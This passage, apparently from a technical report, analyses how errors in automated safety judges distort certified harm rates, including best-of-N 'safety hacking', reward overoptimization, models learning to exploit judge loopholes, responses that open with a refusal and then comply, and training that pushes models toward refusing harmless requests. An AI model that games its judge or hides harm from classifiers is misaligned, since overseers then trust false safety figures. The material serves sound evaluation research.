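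A separate line of research seeks guarantees about the true objective. *High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) proposes POSTPI, an algorithm that learns from human preference data and offers high-confidence guarantees on performance without direct knowledge of the true reward. For HC-RLHF, the missing quantity is the average error $\mathbb{E}[e]$ on the candidate's own outputs. Before releasing the model, the developer could estimate this error by having people label a random sample of the 4,000 outputs that the safety test already generates.

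## Calculating how far judge errors can move a harm rate

A yes-or-no judge is easier to analyze than a cost score because the judge's sensitivity and specificity and the true harm rate determine how many outputs it flags on average. A developer can therefore calculate how wrong a certificate would be for any assumed sensitivity and specificity.

### From the true rate to the judged rate

An output can receive a flag in two ways. Either it is harmful and the judge catches it, which has probability $\theta q_1$, or it is harmless and the judge flags it by mistake, which has probability $(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$. The judged rate is the sum:

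$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0) = (1-q_0) + J\theta$$

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) both build on this equation, which medical researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect tests.

The second form is a straight line in θ with slope J and an intercept equal to the false-alarm rate, $1-q_0$. In the running example, $p = 0.03 + 0.77\,\theta$, so the judge would flag 3% of the outputs of a model that never produced harm. It flags 4.54% of the reference model's outputs and 5.31% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model's true harm rate is 50% higher than the reference model's, but its flagged rate is only 17% higher.

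Subtracting θ from $p$ gives the bias:

$$p-\theta = (1-\theta)(1-q_0) - \theta(1-q_1)$$

The first term is the share of all outputs that are false alarms, and the second is the share that are missed harm. In the example they are 2.91% and 0.60%, so the judge overstates the harm rate by 2.31 percentage points. The two terms cancel when

$$\theta^* = \frac{1-q_0}{(1-q_0)+(1-q_1)} = \frac{1-q_0}{2-q_0-q_1}.$$

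The judged harm rate is too high when the true rate is below this crossing point, θ*, and too low when it is above. For the example judge, θ* is 0.03/0.23, or about 13%. Even an imperfect judge gives the right answer for a model whose true harm rate equals θ*. Fiedler writes that the raw judged rate is unbiased only for a perfect judge, which is true if the judge has to be right at every harm rate.

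Lee and colleagues derive the same crossing point for accuracy. In their example, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones overstates any accuracy below 75%. As a detector of wrong answers, this judge has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, and it understates any error rate above 25%.

More judge labels do not reduce the bias. Increasing the number of labels from 50,000 to 500,000 narrows the 95% interval for the judged rate from 5.11%–5.51% to 5.25%–5.37%, but the interval is still centred on 5.31%. If we tested the fine-tuned model against a 4% limit using raw judge labels, we would reject it practically every time, although it meets that limit.

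According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, most evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as correct or apply heuristic fixes, such as combining verdicts from several prompts. Combining verdicts can make a judge more consistent, and perhaps more accurate, but the combined judge still has a sensitivity and a specificity, so the same equation applies to it.

The bias varies greatly between real judges. The next table applies the equation to a model with a true harm rate of 3%, using the error rates of the four judges in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*

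| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Crossing point | Judged rate when the truth is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench-Llama-2-13b-cls | 0.97 | 0.84 | 84% | 18.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.65 | 0.87 | 27% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.17 | 0.99 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.06 | 0.99 | 1.1% | 1.2% |

These figures are rough, partly because the specificities are rounded to two decimals, which matters when almost every output is harmless. If the 7B Qwen judge's specificity were 0.995, its judged rate would be 1.0%. The judges might also behave differently on ordinary outputs than on the jailbreak attempts in that test. Even so, the best of the four judges by Youden's J gives the highest judged rate, six times the true rate, while the two worst give rates that look reassuring.

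### How a judge with few false alarms produces a false certificate

Overstating harm costs a developer a certificate that the model deserved. Understating it is the dangerous error, and for rare harms it takes a particular kind of judge: one that almost never raises a false alarm but misses a good deal of harm. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.999. For the fine-tuned model,

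$$p = 0.03 \times 0.50 + 0.97 \times 0.001 = 1.6\%.$$

With 50,000 judge labels, the 95% upper bound on the judged rate is about 1.7%. The developer therefore certifies a model as "below 2%" when its harm rate is 3%. This judge's crossing point is 0.2%, so it understates harm for nearly any model worth worrying about.

A larger sample makes the false certificate more likely. With 1,000 judge labels, the exact test for a 2% limit passes the model if the judge flags 12 outputs or fewer, which happens about 19% of the time. With 50,000 labels, the model almost always passes. As the number of labels grows, the chance of passing approaches 100% for any model with a true harm rate below 3.8%, the rate at which this judge flags 2% of outputs. The nominal 5% risk of false certification applies only to statements about the judge's flag rate, $p$.

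A developer could arrive at such a judge without intending to deceive. False alarms are annoying, and anyone who reads the flagged outputs will find them, but missed harm is among the tens of thousands of outputs that nobody reads. If the developer keeps revising the judge's instructions to remove false alarms, specificity will rise, and sensitivity may fall without anyone noticing.

### Why agreement with humans hides missed harm

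Developers often vouch for a judge by reporting how often its verdicts match human labels. In terms of the two error rates, agreement is

$$\Pr(\text{agree}) = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta) q_0.$$

Sensitivity has a weight of θ in this sum. When 3% of outputs are harmful, a judge can lose all its sensitivity and its agreement will drop by at most three percentage points. An improvement in specificity from 0.97 to 1 would make up for nearly all of that. The judge that always answers "safe" beats the example judge on agreement but loses to the judge that produced the false certificate:

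| Judge | Agreement at 3% harm | Agreement at 50% harm | J | Judged rate when the truth is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.50, specificity 0.999 | 98.4% | 75.0% | 0.50 | 1.6% |
| Always "safe" | 97.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0% |
| Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.97 | 96.5% | 88.5% | 0.77 | 5.3% |

When half the outputs in a test set are harmful, agreement is the simple average of sensitivity and specificity, and the example judge ranks first on agreement. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the developer also states what share of the test set was harmful.

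Fiedler recommends checking and reporting J before relying on estimates based on a judge. J does not depend on how common harm is, but it cannot replace the two error rates because it does not determine the bias. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.99 has the same J as the example judge, 0.77, but the measured harm rate for the 3% model would be 3.3% instead of 5.3%.

### Bounds that need little knowledge of the judge

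Agreement does have one legitimate use. Let $d$ be the disagreement rate, the share of outputs on which the judge and the human standard differ:

$$d = (1-\theta)(1-q_0) + \theta(1-q_1)$$

Chen and colleagues use this quantity in a variance formula, but it also limits the bias. The bias is false alarms minus missed harm, while $d$ is false alarms plus missed harm, so the bias can never be larger than $d$ in either direction:

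$$|p-\theta| \le d, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad \theta \le p + d.$$

The inequality can be used without knowing the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately. It would have prevented the false certificate, because a judged rate of 1.6% with 98.4% agreement allows a true rate of up to 3.2%, which is above the 2% limit the developer wanted to certify. Agreement has to be very high to support a low limit. Here, the 1.6% disagreement is nearly as large as the limit itself. Agreement also has to be measured on outputs like those the certificate covers, because the disagreement rate $d$ depends on how many of them are harmful.

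OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, shows how wide this bound can be. An automated grader extracted and checked factual claims in ChatGPT answers, and human reviewers who checked the same claims agreed with it 75% of the time. Taken alone, that agreement rate allows the measured error rate to be wrong by as much as 25 percentage points. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the humans did. If so, the measured rate is off by less than 25 points, but the human labels can't be treated as the truth, and anyone making this argument needs a better standard for judging both the grader and the humans. For factual claims one can look up the answer, but for harm the only better standard is usually more careful human judgment.

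A second bound requires only a lower limit on sensitivity. The flagged outputs include all the harmful ones that the judge caught, so $p \ge \theta q_1$, and hence

$$\theta \le \frac{p}{q_1}.$$

False alarms can only make this bound looser, so specificity can be anything. In practice both $p$ and $q_1$ are estimates, and the developer has to divide the allowed error probability δ between them. With $p_U$ an upper confidence bound on the judged rate that fails with probability at most δ/2, and $q_L$ a lower confidence bound on sensitivity that fails with probability at most δ/2, the chance that either one fails is at most δ. The statement

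$$\theta \le \frac{p_U}{q_L}$$

then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. An even split is only a convention. When the judge labels are plentiful and the human labels scarce, giving most of δ to the sensitivity estimate makes the result tighter.

In the running example, $p_U$ is 5.51%. If the judge catches 24 of the 30 harmful outputs in the calibration set, $q_L$ is about 0.61, and the bound on the harm rate is 9.0%. The 1,000 human labels would contain about 35 disagreements, so the upper bound on $d$ is 4.8%. Adding this to $p_U$ gives a disagreement bound of 10.3%. Both bounds are much weaker than the 4.05% that the developer gets by ignoring the judge and counting the 30 harmful outputs directly, because neither subtracts the judge's many false alarms. To get a tighter bound from the judge's labels, the developer has to estimate specificity as well and solve the equation for θ, a correction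 that a later section develops. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* takes an intermediate approach and builds information about the true and false positive rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate.

The sensitivity bound is most useful when the judge flags very little. Suppose it flags none of 10,000 outputs. With δ = 0.05 split evenly,

$$p_U = 1 - 0.025^{1/10000} = 0.037\%.$$

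If the developer has shown that sensitivity is at least 0.61, the harm rate is at most 0.06%. With a sensitivity of at least 0.50, the bound is 0.074%. With a sensitivity of 0.06, the measured value for the smallest judge in the table above, the bound is 0.61%, more than 16 times the bound on the judged rate.

If the judge's sensitivity is unknown, its labels cannot bound the harm rate. The judge that always answers "safe" would flag none of the 10,000 outputs whether all of them were harmless or all were harmful. Because the labels would be the same, no calculation on them alone can distinguish the two cases, even if the judge labelled ten million outputs.

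The less often a model appears to produce harmful outputs, the harder it is to measure the judge's sensitivity on that model's outputs. A random sample of 1,000 human-labeled outputs from such a model may well contain no harmful ones, and then it cannot be used to estimate how many the judge would catch. The developer can collect harmful outputs from other models or from red-teaming, but the judge's sensitivity may differ on those.

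*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, relies on a similar assumption to support a very low threshold. The researchers audited about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none in GPT-5.4. They conclude that no new kind occurs in more than 0.00286% of cases. A behaviour at that rate would occur 20 times on average in the sample, and they calculate that it would be very unlikely to occur fewer than ten times. They assume that the audit finds every new kind of behaviour that occurs at least ten times. If the audit instead recognized each instance independently with probability one half, and needed ten recognized instances to report a new behaviour, the threshold would double to 0.0057%. Williams and colleagues state their assumption openly and describe their evidence for it, one past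 success with a fairly common behaviour, as limited.

### A published harassment rate

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would be graded as violating OpenAI's harassment policy. To estimate this rate, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use, had the new model GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and labelled the new replies automatically. The resulting rate fits the definition of θ better than most published figures do. System cards usually also score models on deliberately difficult prompts, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on those prompts do not represent average traffic.

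The phrase "would be graded as violating" is careful because it describes the judged rate $p$. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of that model's outputs "will not violate our harassment policy". That is a statement about θ, though it also came from automatic labels.

With $p = 0.0086\%$ in the equation, the grader's specificity on this traffic must be at least about 99.99% unless a large share of all turns really are harassment, because false alarms cannot outnumber flags. The true rate could still be zero, since a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 11,600 would produce the published figure from a model that never harassed anyone.

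The upper bound on the true rate depends on the grader's sensitivity, the share of violations it catches. If the grader catches 84% of violations, the true rate is at most 10.2 per 100,000. If it catches half, the limit is 17.2, and if it catches 6%, the limit is 143. The section of the card that presents the forecast gives no sensitivity, specificity or rate of agreement with human reviewers, so readers can't derive an upper bound from it. OpenAI cautions that the labels may have limited precision for rare behaviours and describes them as a directional signal. In the technical sense, however, precision concerns false alarms, and the true rate can exceed the published one only if the grader misses violations.

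The section's text also does not give the number of turns in the sample. If it were 300,000, the figure would be based on about 26 flagged turns, and the 95% upper bound on the judged rate alone would be about 12 per 100,000. A judge sensitivity of one half would distort the figure more than that sampling error.

OpenAI has tested these forecasts, but the test cannot reveal errors in the grader. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts for earlier models with rates measured after release and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For harassment by GPT-5.4, the forecast was 36.5 per 100,000 turns and the measured rate was 63.4. But both numbers came from the same graders, GPT-5 Thinking models with fixed instructions. If the graders missed half of all harassment both before and after release, the comparison would be unchanged. The test shows how well the simulation predicts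 graded rates, which is useful for spotting a sudden deterioration. Williams and colleagues rely on earlier validation for the graders' accuracy and acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect.

OpenAI had disclosed more about a different judge in the GPT-5 card. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning flagged deception in about 2.1% of responses from gpt-5-thinking. On an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, the monitor flagged 84% of the deceptive ones (its recall), and 81% of the conversations it flagged were deceptive (its precision). If that recall also applies to real traffic, the true rate is at most 2.1%/0.84, or 2.5%. If the precision applies as well, the true rate is 2.1% × 0.81/0.84, or about 2.0%, because the false flags nearly offset the missed cases.

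The precision is the weaker of the two assumptions, because it depends on how much deception the validation set contained. If half of the validation conversations had been deceptive, the published figures would imply a false-alarm rate of nearly 20%, and the monitor would have flagged about a fifth of all real responses instead of 2.1%. So either no more than about 10% of the validation conversations were deceptive, or the monitor behaved differently on real traffic. The card doesn't report what share of the validation conversations were deceptive or how many there were. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a lower confidence bound on recall, so the 2.5% is an estimate with no stated confidence.

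An agreement figure alone would not establish the harassment rate. If people and the grader agreed on 99.99% of turns, the disagreement bound would still allow a true rate of 18.6 per 100,000, more than twice the published rate. An estimate of the grader's sensitivity would be more useful, but random sampling is an impractical way to get one. If the true rate is near 8.6 per 100,000, people would have to read about 350,000 randomly chosen turns to find 30 violations, and even 30 would leave a wide interval for the sensitivity.

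## How optimization selects outputs that the cost model scores wrongly

A judge's sensitivity, which the calculations so far treated as fixed, is an average over the harmful outputs of one particular model, and training changes those outputs. Suppose a developer rewards a model for helpful answers and penalizes answers that a cost model flags. Training then makes flagged harmful answers rarer, but it can make the harmful answers that the cost model misses more common, because they carry no penalty and a full answer to a dangerous question often earns a high helpfulness score. The judged harm rate then falls while the true rate falls more slowly, or even rises.

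LARA, the method from Chittepu and colleagues, ranks sampled answers by reward minus λ times learned cost. In terms of the perfect cost $C^*$ and the cost model's error $e=C^*-C$, this score is

$$R-\lambda C = R-\lambda C^* + \lambda e.$$

Between two equally helpful and equally harmful answers, the method picks the one whose harm the cost model underestimates more.

### Picking the best answer that passes a filter

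Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyze a simpler pipeline. It samples $N$ independent answers to one prompt, discards those that a safety filter flags, and returns the remaining answer with the highest learned reward. They call it safety hacking when the returned answer passes the filter but is truly harmful. (They call such answers false positives, because "positive" in their paper means safe. Here they are missed harm.)

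The analysis separates contamination from amplification. Contamination is the share κ of passed answers that are harmful. In the running example, the judge passes 47,345 answers, of which 300 are harmful, so κ is 0.63%. Choosing at random among the passed answers would return a harmful one 0.63% of the time, however many answers the pipeline sampled. Amplification is any increase over κ that comes from ranking the passed answers by reward.

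The ranking only ever returns the top answer, so amplification depends on the highest rewards in each group. Let $\Psi_A(t)$ be the probability that one sampled answer is harmless, passes the filter and has a reward above $t$, and let $\Psi_B(t)$ be the same probability for a harmful answer. A harmful answer is certain to win if at least one harmful passed answer scores above $t$ and no harmless one does. Therefore

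$$\Pr(\text{safety hacking}) \ge \big(1-\Psi_A(t)\big)^N - \big(1-\Psi_A(t)-\Psi_B(t)\big)^N.$$

The first term is the probability that no harmless passed answer scores above $t$, and the subtracted term is the probability that no passed answer of either kind does. If the cost model misses the harm in 1% of all answers, and these answers have a higher reward than any harmless answer, the bound is 63% at $N=100$ and 99% at $N=500$.

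Harmful answers don't need such a clean advantage. Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 whenever some sequence of thresholds $t_N$ satisfies

$$N\,\Psi_A(t_N)\to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad N\,\Psi_B(t_N)\to\infty.$$

$N\Psi$ is the expected number of such answers in the sample. The condition is that, above some reward level, a large enough sample will contain many harmful passed answers and almost no harmless ones. It can hold even if harmless answers have much higher rewards on average. For example, it holds if the true rewards are bounded and the reward model's errors are roughly normal, with a wider spread on harmful passed answers than on harmless ones.

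A filter's average accuracy does not predict harm after selection. Wachi and colleagues give an example with two possible answers, a harmless one with probability 1 − ε and a harmful one with probability ε. The filter passes both, and the reward model scores the harmful one slightly higher. The pipeline therefore returns the harmful answer whenever it appears among the N samples, which happens with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For small ε, this is about 63% after 1/ε samples and 95% after 3/ε. As ε shrinks, the average errors of the filter and the reward model both shrink toward zero, but halving ε only doubles the number of samples needed to reach the same probability of harm.

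In the running example, missed harm is 0.6% of all outputs. If it were equally likely on every prompt and always earned the top reward, best-of-500 selection would return a harmful answer about 95% of the time. Missed harm is probably concentrated on certain prompts, though, which limits how far selection can raise its overall rate. If it occurs on only 2% of prompts, that rate cannot exceed 2%.

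### Simulated and real answers

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory in a simulation. Each answer had a 39% chance of being harmless and passing and a 1% chance of being harmful and passing, and the rest were correctly rejected. The harmless answers had a true reward of 0.8 and the harmful ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on harmless answers and 1.0 on harmful ones. As the number of sampled answers $N$ rose from 1 to 8,192, the rate of safety hacking rose from 0.023 to 0.9996, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. When they set both standard deviations to 0.2, the rate of safety hacking instead fell to zero by $N=32$.

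They then sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 prompts from public collections of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3, a trained safety classifier, filtered the answers. Two reward models ranked the same filtered answers in separate runs:

| Reward model | Safety hacking at N = 1 | At N = 256 | Share at N = 256 where a harmful answer outranked a harmless one |
|---|---|---|---|
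| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 5.3% |

In the remaining cases at $N=256$, about 1.6%, every answer that passed the filter was harmful. This share was the same under both reward models because the filter and the answers were the same, so the whole difference between 13.4% and 6.8% came from ranking. Dai and colleagues trained Beaver, the reward model from Safe RLHF, on helpfulness rankings kept separate from harm. This may be why it favoured harmful answers here, but two reward models are too few to tell.

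The increase with Beaver is real but modest, and much smaller than in the simulation. With a different filter, ShieldGemma, the rate rose only from 12.1% to 14.8%. The "harmful" labels came from another classifier, the HarmBench model that raised many false alarms in the earlier comparison of jailbreak judges. Wachi and colleagues say explicitly that they do not treat its labels as ground truth. This caution is especially important here because ranking can also select harmless answers that the HarmBench model wrongly flags. Some of the rise from 9.1% to 13.4% could therefore be amplified false alarms, and human labels on a few hundred of the selected answers would show how much.

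### Staying close to the reference

Amplification requires the final policy to concentrate on a few answers, so a limit on concentration also limits amplification. Wachi and colleagues measure concentration with a coverage coefficient $C_\pi$. It is the average, over the final policy's own outputs, of how many times more likely the policy makes each output than the reference does, where "reference" means the original model restricted to outputs that pass the filter. A policy identical to that reference has $C_\pi=1$. For any policy π that only returns passed outputs,

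$$\big|\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{harmful}) - \kappa\big| \le \sqrt{(C_\pi-1)\,\kappa(1-\kappa)}.$$

With κ = 2% and a coefficient of 5, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{4\times0.02\times0.98}=0.28$, so up to 30% of outputs can be missed harm. A policy can reach this limit by making every harmful passed output 15 times as likely, which raises their share from 2% to 30%. The share of harmless ones falls from 98% to 70%, and the coefficient is 0.30 × 15 + 0.70 × 0.714, or 5.

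Picking the best of ten passed answers already gives a coefficient of about 5.3 when no rewards are tied. The general bound is loose for this policy, whose worst case is 18% ($1-0.98^{10}=0.18$). When harm is rare, the bound allows large relative increases even for policies very close to the reference. To guarantee that selection at most doubles the running example's 0.63%, the coefficient would have to stay below 1.0064, which leaves almost no room for optimization.

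Reinforcement learning usually penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the same probability ratio, measured in nats. This penalty gives weaker protection against rare harms. A policy one nat from the reference could, in the worst case, raise the example's 0.63% to about 32%.

Still, a bound that holds for every $N$ is useful, and policies may do much better in practice than the worst case. Wachi and colleagues propose a sampling rule that weights answers by reward instead of always taking the top one. In the simulation, their settings keep the coefficient at or below 5. The bound would then permit a rate of about 34%, but the observed rate never exceeded 2.4%.

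Even a policy that copies the reference exactly returns missed harm at rate κ, and the developer needs human labels to know what κ is. Staying close to the reference is also not always safer. With the Skywork reward model, whose highest scores went mostly to harmless answers, the cautious rule returned harmful answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for choosing the highest-scoring answer.

### Overoptimization during training

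Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged, while training can move it to outputs the original would almost never produce. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, provided the classic measurements. They needed more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for the humans and supplied comparisons for training smaller proxy models. When they optimized a language model against a proxy, the gold score rose and later fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed

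$$R(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning worked like stopping early. It changed how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance.

Gao and colleagues also worked out a case in which more optimization always helps. If true scores and errors are independent and normal, the apparent gain from selection is split between them in proportion to their variances. For example, if true costs had a standard deviation of 10 and errors had one of 5, 80% of any apparent reduction in harm would be real. The gold score eventually fell in their experiments, so the errors there must have violated these assumptions. However, those scores measured general quality rather than harm, and the gold scores came from a model.

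Mathematics gives a cleaner test, because a program can check the answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems, with a frozen AI judge of correctness as the only source of reward. If a wrong answer plays the role of a harmful output, the judge's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. These are the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

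| Judge | Sensitivity before training | Sensitivity after 101–150 steps | Model's accuracy before training | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55% | 1% | 33% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 74% | 14% | 33% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 53% | 33% | 33% |

Larger judges held up better, but all three lost much of their sensitivity. By step 150 the 3B judge was rejecting only 9% of answers to held-out problems. Dividing by its sensitivity before training, as in the bound $\theta\le p/q_1$, would put the error rate at no more than about 12%. The true error rate was 75%. (A small part of the gap comes from differences in how Wang sampled the answers.)

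The lack of accuracy gains is harder to attribute to the judge, because training the same model on the correct answers also produced no detectable gain. The difference is clearer for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy rose by 5.4 points with correct answers as the reward and by at most 4 points at any stage with any judge.

A judge that scores better on a test set may be easier to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) compares two judges of mathematical answers, with accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3%. The more accurate judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other judge. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three training runs and the less accurate one in only one of three. The best predictor of which flawed pattern a model would exploit first was how often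 the starting model produced the pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. This product identified the correct pattern in all twelve runs with exploitation, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in only six.

Patterns like the lone brace were too rare to matter in the original model's answers, so Lyu and colleagues planted examples in its fine-tuning data. Without them, no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps. Training may depend less on planted examples to produce harmful answers that a filter misses, since these are often ordinary, useful-looking answers.

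### Training against judges of harm

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied harm directly by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B against Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the responses but were not used in the reward. The main outcome was passed harm, the share of responses to harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe but Jev gave at most a 7% probability of being harmful.

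The result depended on the form of the reward. When Lee, Moon and colleagues turned Jev's probability into a yes-or-no reward, passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two Llama runs, while the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. A developer watching only the benchmark would have concluded that the model had become safer. When they used the probability itself as the reward, passed harm fell in all eleven runs, for instance from 1.48% to 0.54%.

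Even when training makes the model safer, a certificate can understate the remaining harm, because in most of those runs the harm that Jev caught fell faster than the harm it missed. Suppose training starts from the running example's reference model, whose 2% harm rate consists of 1.6% that the judge catches and 0.4% that it misses. If training removes 90% of the caught harm and half of the missed harm, 0.16% and 0.20% remain. The true harm rate falls to 0.36%, but the judge's sensitivity drops from 80% to 44%. A developer who still assumes 80% sensitivity would estimate the harm rate at 0.20%.

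In two runs that trained against WildGuard, an open safety classifier, passed harm rose according to gpt-oss's labels, significantly in one run (from 0.95% to 2.01%), but stayed flat according to Qwen3Guard's. Most of the responses that accounted for the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for.

Human labels weaken these findings somewhat. Annotators reviewed 200 responses from two of the runs with the probability reward. Of the responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial, they judged only 13.3% harmful (interval 5.0% to 23.3%). Measured against the human labels, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss overstated the amount of harm that Jev passed by a factor of seven to nine. The audit did not include the runs with the yes-or-no reward, so the evidence for the rise in those runs comes only from AI labels.

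Other results based on human or separate labels are mixed. In the human checks from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, the classifier passed fewer harmful responses from the model trained against it than from the Safe RLHF model, which had never trained against it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that training a model against Qwen3Guard, with an added penalty for excessive refusal, raised its WildGuard safety score from about 60 to over 97. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), however, the evaluation judge rated trained models' responses as less harmful than human annotators did in two of three environments. Training may not explain all of that gap, since judges also miss harm in unoptimized outputs.

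The experiments suggest that training against a cost model probably lowers the cost model's sensitivity and may increase true harm. They don't justify assuming that every model trained this way has become more harmful. The loss of sensitivity alone is a problem for a certificate, because any correction that uses error rates measured before training will be wrong.

### Pessimistic costs and fresh labels

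A pessimistic cost gives uncertain outputs the benefit of no doubt. One version trains several cost models and uses the highest cost that any of them assigns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, cite several studies in which pessimism and ensembles reduced overoptimization. An ensemble helps only when at least one member recognizes the harm. Two judges that each miss 20% of harmful outputs would both miss 4% if their errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, both would miss

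$$0.2^2 + 0.6\times0.2\times0.8 = 13.6\%.$$

Stricter costs also encourage models to refuse harmless requests. A model trained with Qwen3Guard as the only reward became almost perfectly safe by refusing often. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for questions about images. Under a hand-written reward that favoured refusals, the reward kept rising while a separate judge rated the answers worse and worse. Refusals do not invalidate a harm certificate, but a developer is unlikely to release a model that refuses everything, and relaxing the cost brings back some of the missed harm.

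Another remedy is to have people label outputs from the newly trained model and retrain the cost model on those labels. This addresses the problem directly because the new labels cover the outputs that training has made common. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold-standard reward model in place of people and found that overoptimization shrank with each round. The improvement started to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimization always remained.

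Collecting more labels on the original model's outputs is much less effective. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL divergence that the data can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the divergence that 10,000 comparisons support would take roughly 100 million comparisons. Their experiments fitted this relationship closely, though they treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores of general quality as the truth.

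Retraining a cost model also changes its error rates. If the developer trains the language model again using the retrained cost model, the labels used for retraining no longer represent the language model's final outputs, so the developer needs a new calibration set to certify the harm rate.

### A separate judge for certification

The most direct protection is to certify with a judge that had no role in training. Training then doesn't reward the language model for exploiting that judge's particular mistakes. The developer also has to keep the judge out of every other decision before the test. A developer who scores twenty saved versions of the model with the certifying judge and releases the best one has selected on that judge's errors, just as best-of-20 sampling would.

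A separate judge still fails if it makes the same mistakes as the training judge. Before any training, Lee, Moon and colleagues tested Jev on 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, and Jev confidently passed 30 of them. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 10.9% of the 267, so it should have missed about three of those 30 if its errors were independent of Jev's. Instead it missed 15, and WildGuard missed 16. If training concentrates the remaining harm on outputs that Jev passes, a certifying judge that normally misses about a tenth of harmful outputs could miss half of those that remain.

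Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far judges' errors overlap when they choose between two responses. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation $\bar\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges in terms of statistical precision. Their main panel of ten judges was worth 3.5. On pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public data set about harmful and harmless answers, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an error correlation of 0.60, which makes the three worth about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a panel of nine that was worth about two and did worse than its best single member.

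Choosing judges from different companies is therefore not enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when they share a developer or base architecture, but also when the models are individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges shared far fewer errors with small open-weight judges than with one another. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges on the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs from about 2.0 to 3.1. For certification, a weaker judge of a different kind may add more than a second frontier model, as long as its sensitivity is high enough to be useful.

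Even judges with different designs can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges like Jev, which return only a probability, with general-purpose language models. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. The paper's suggested causes include similar training, overly literal reading of the instructions, conventions missing from the instructions, and disagreement among the human raters.

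That last cause may matter most for harm. In the audit by Lee, Moon and colleagues, Jev confidently passed ten responses whose final human label was harmful, and GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. But the two annotators had disagreed on all ten. Some of the errors these models seem to share may therefore reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful, which adding a third or fourth judge would not resolve.

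## Choosing which outputs humans label

The developer in the running example can collect 1,000 human labels, and only these labels connect the certificate to harm as people understand it. Before labeling starts, the developer has to decide whose outputs to label, how to sample them, how many to label, and who should label them.

### Labelling the final model's outputs

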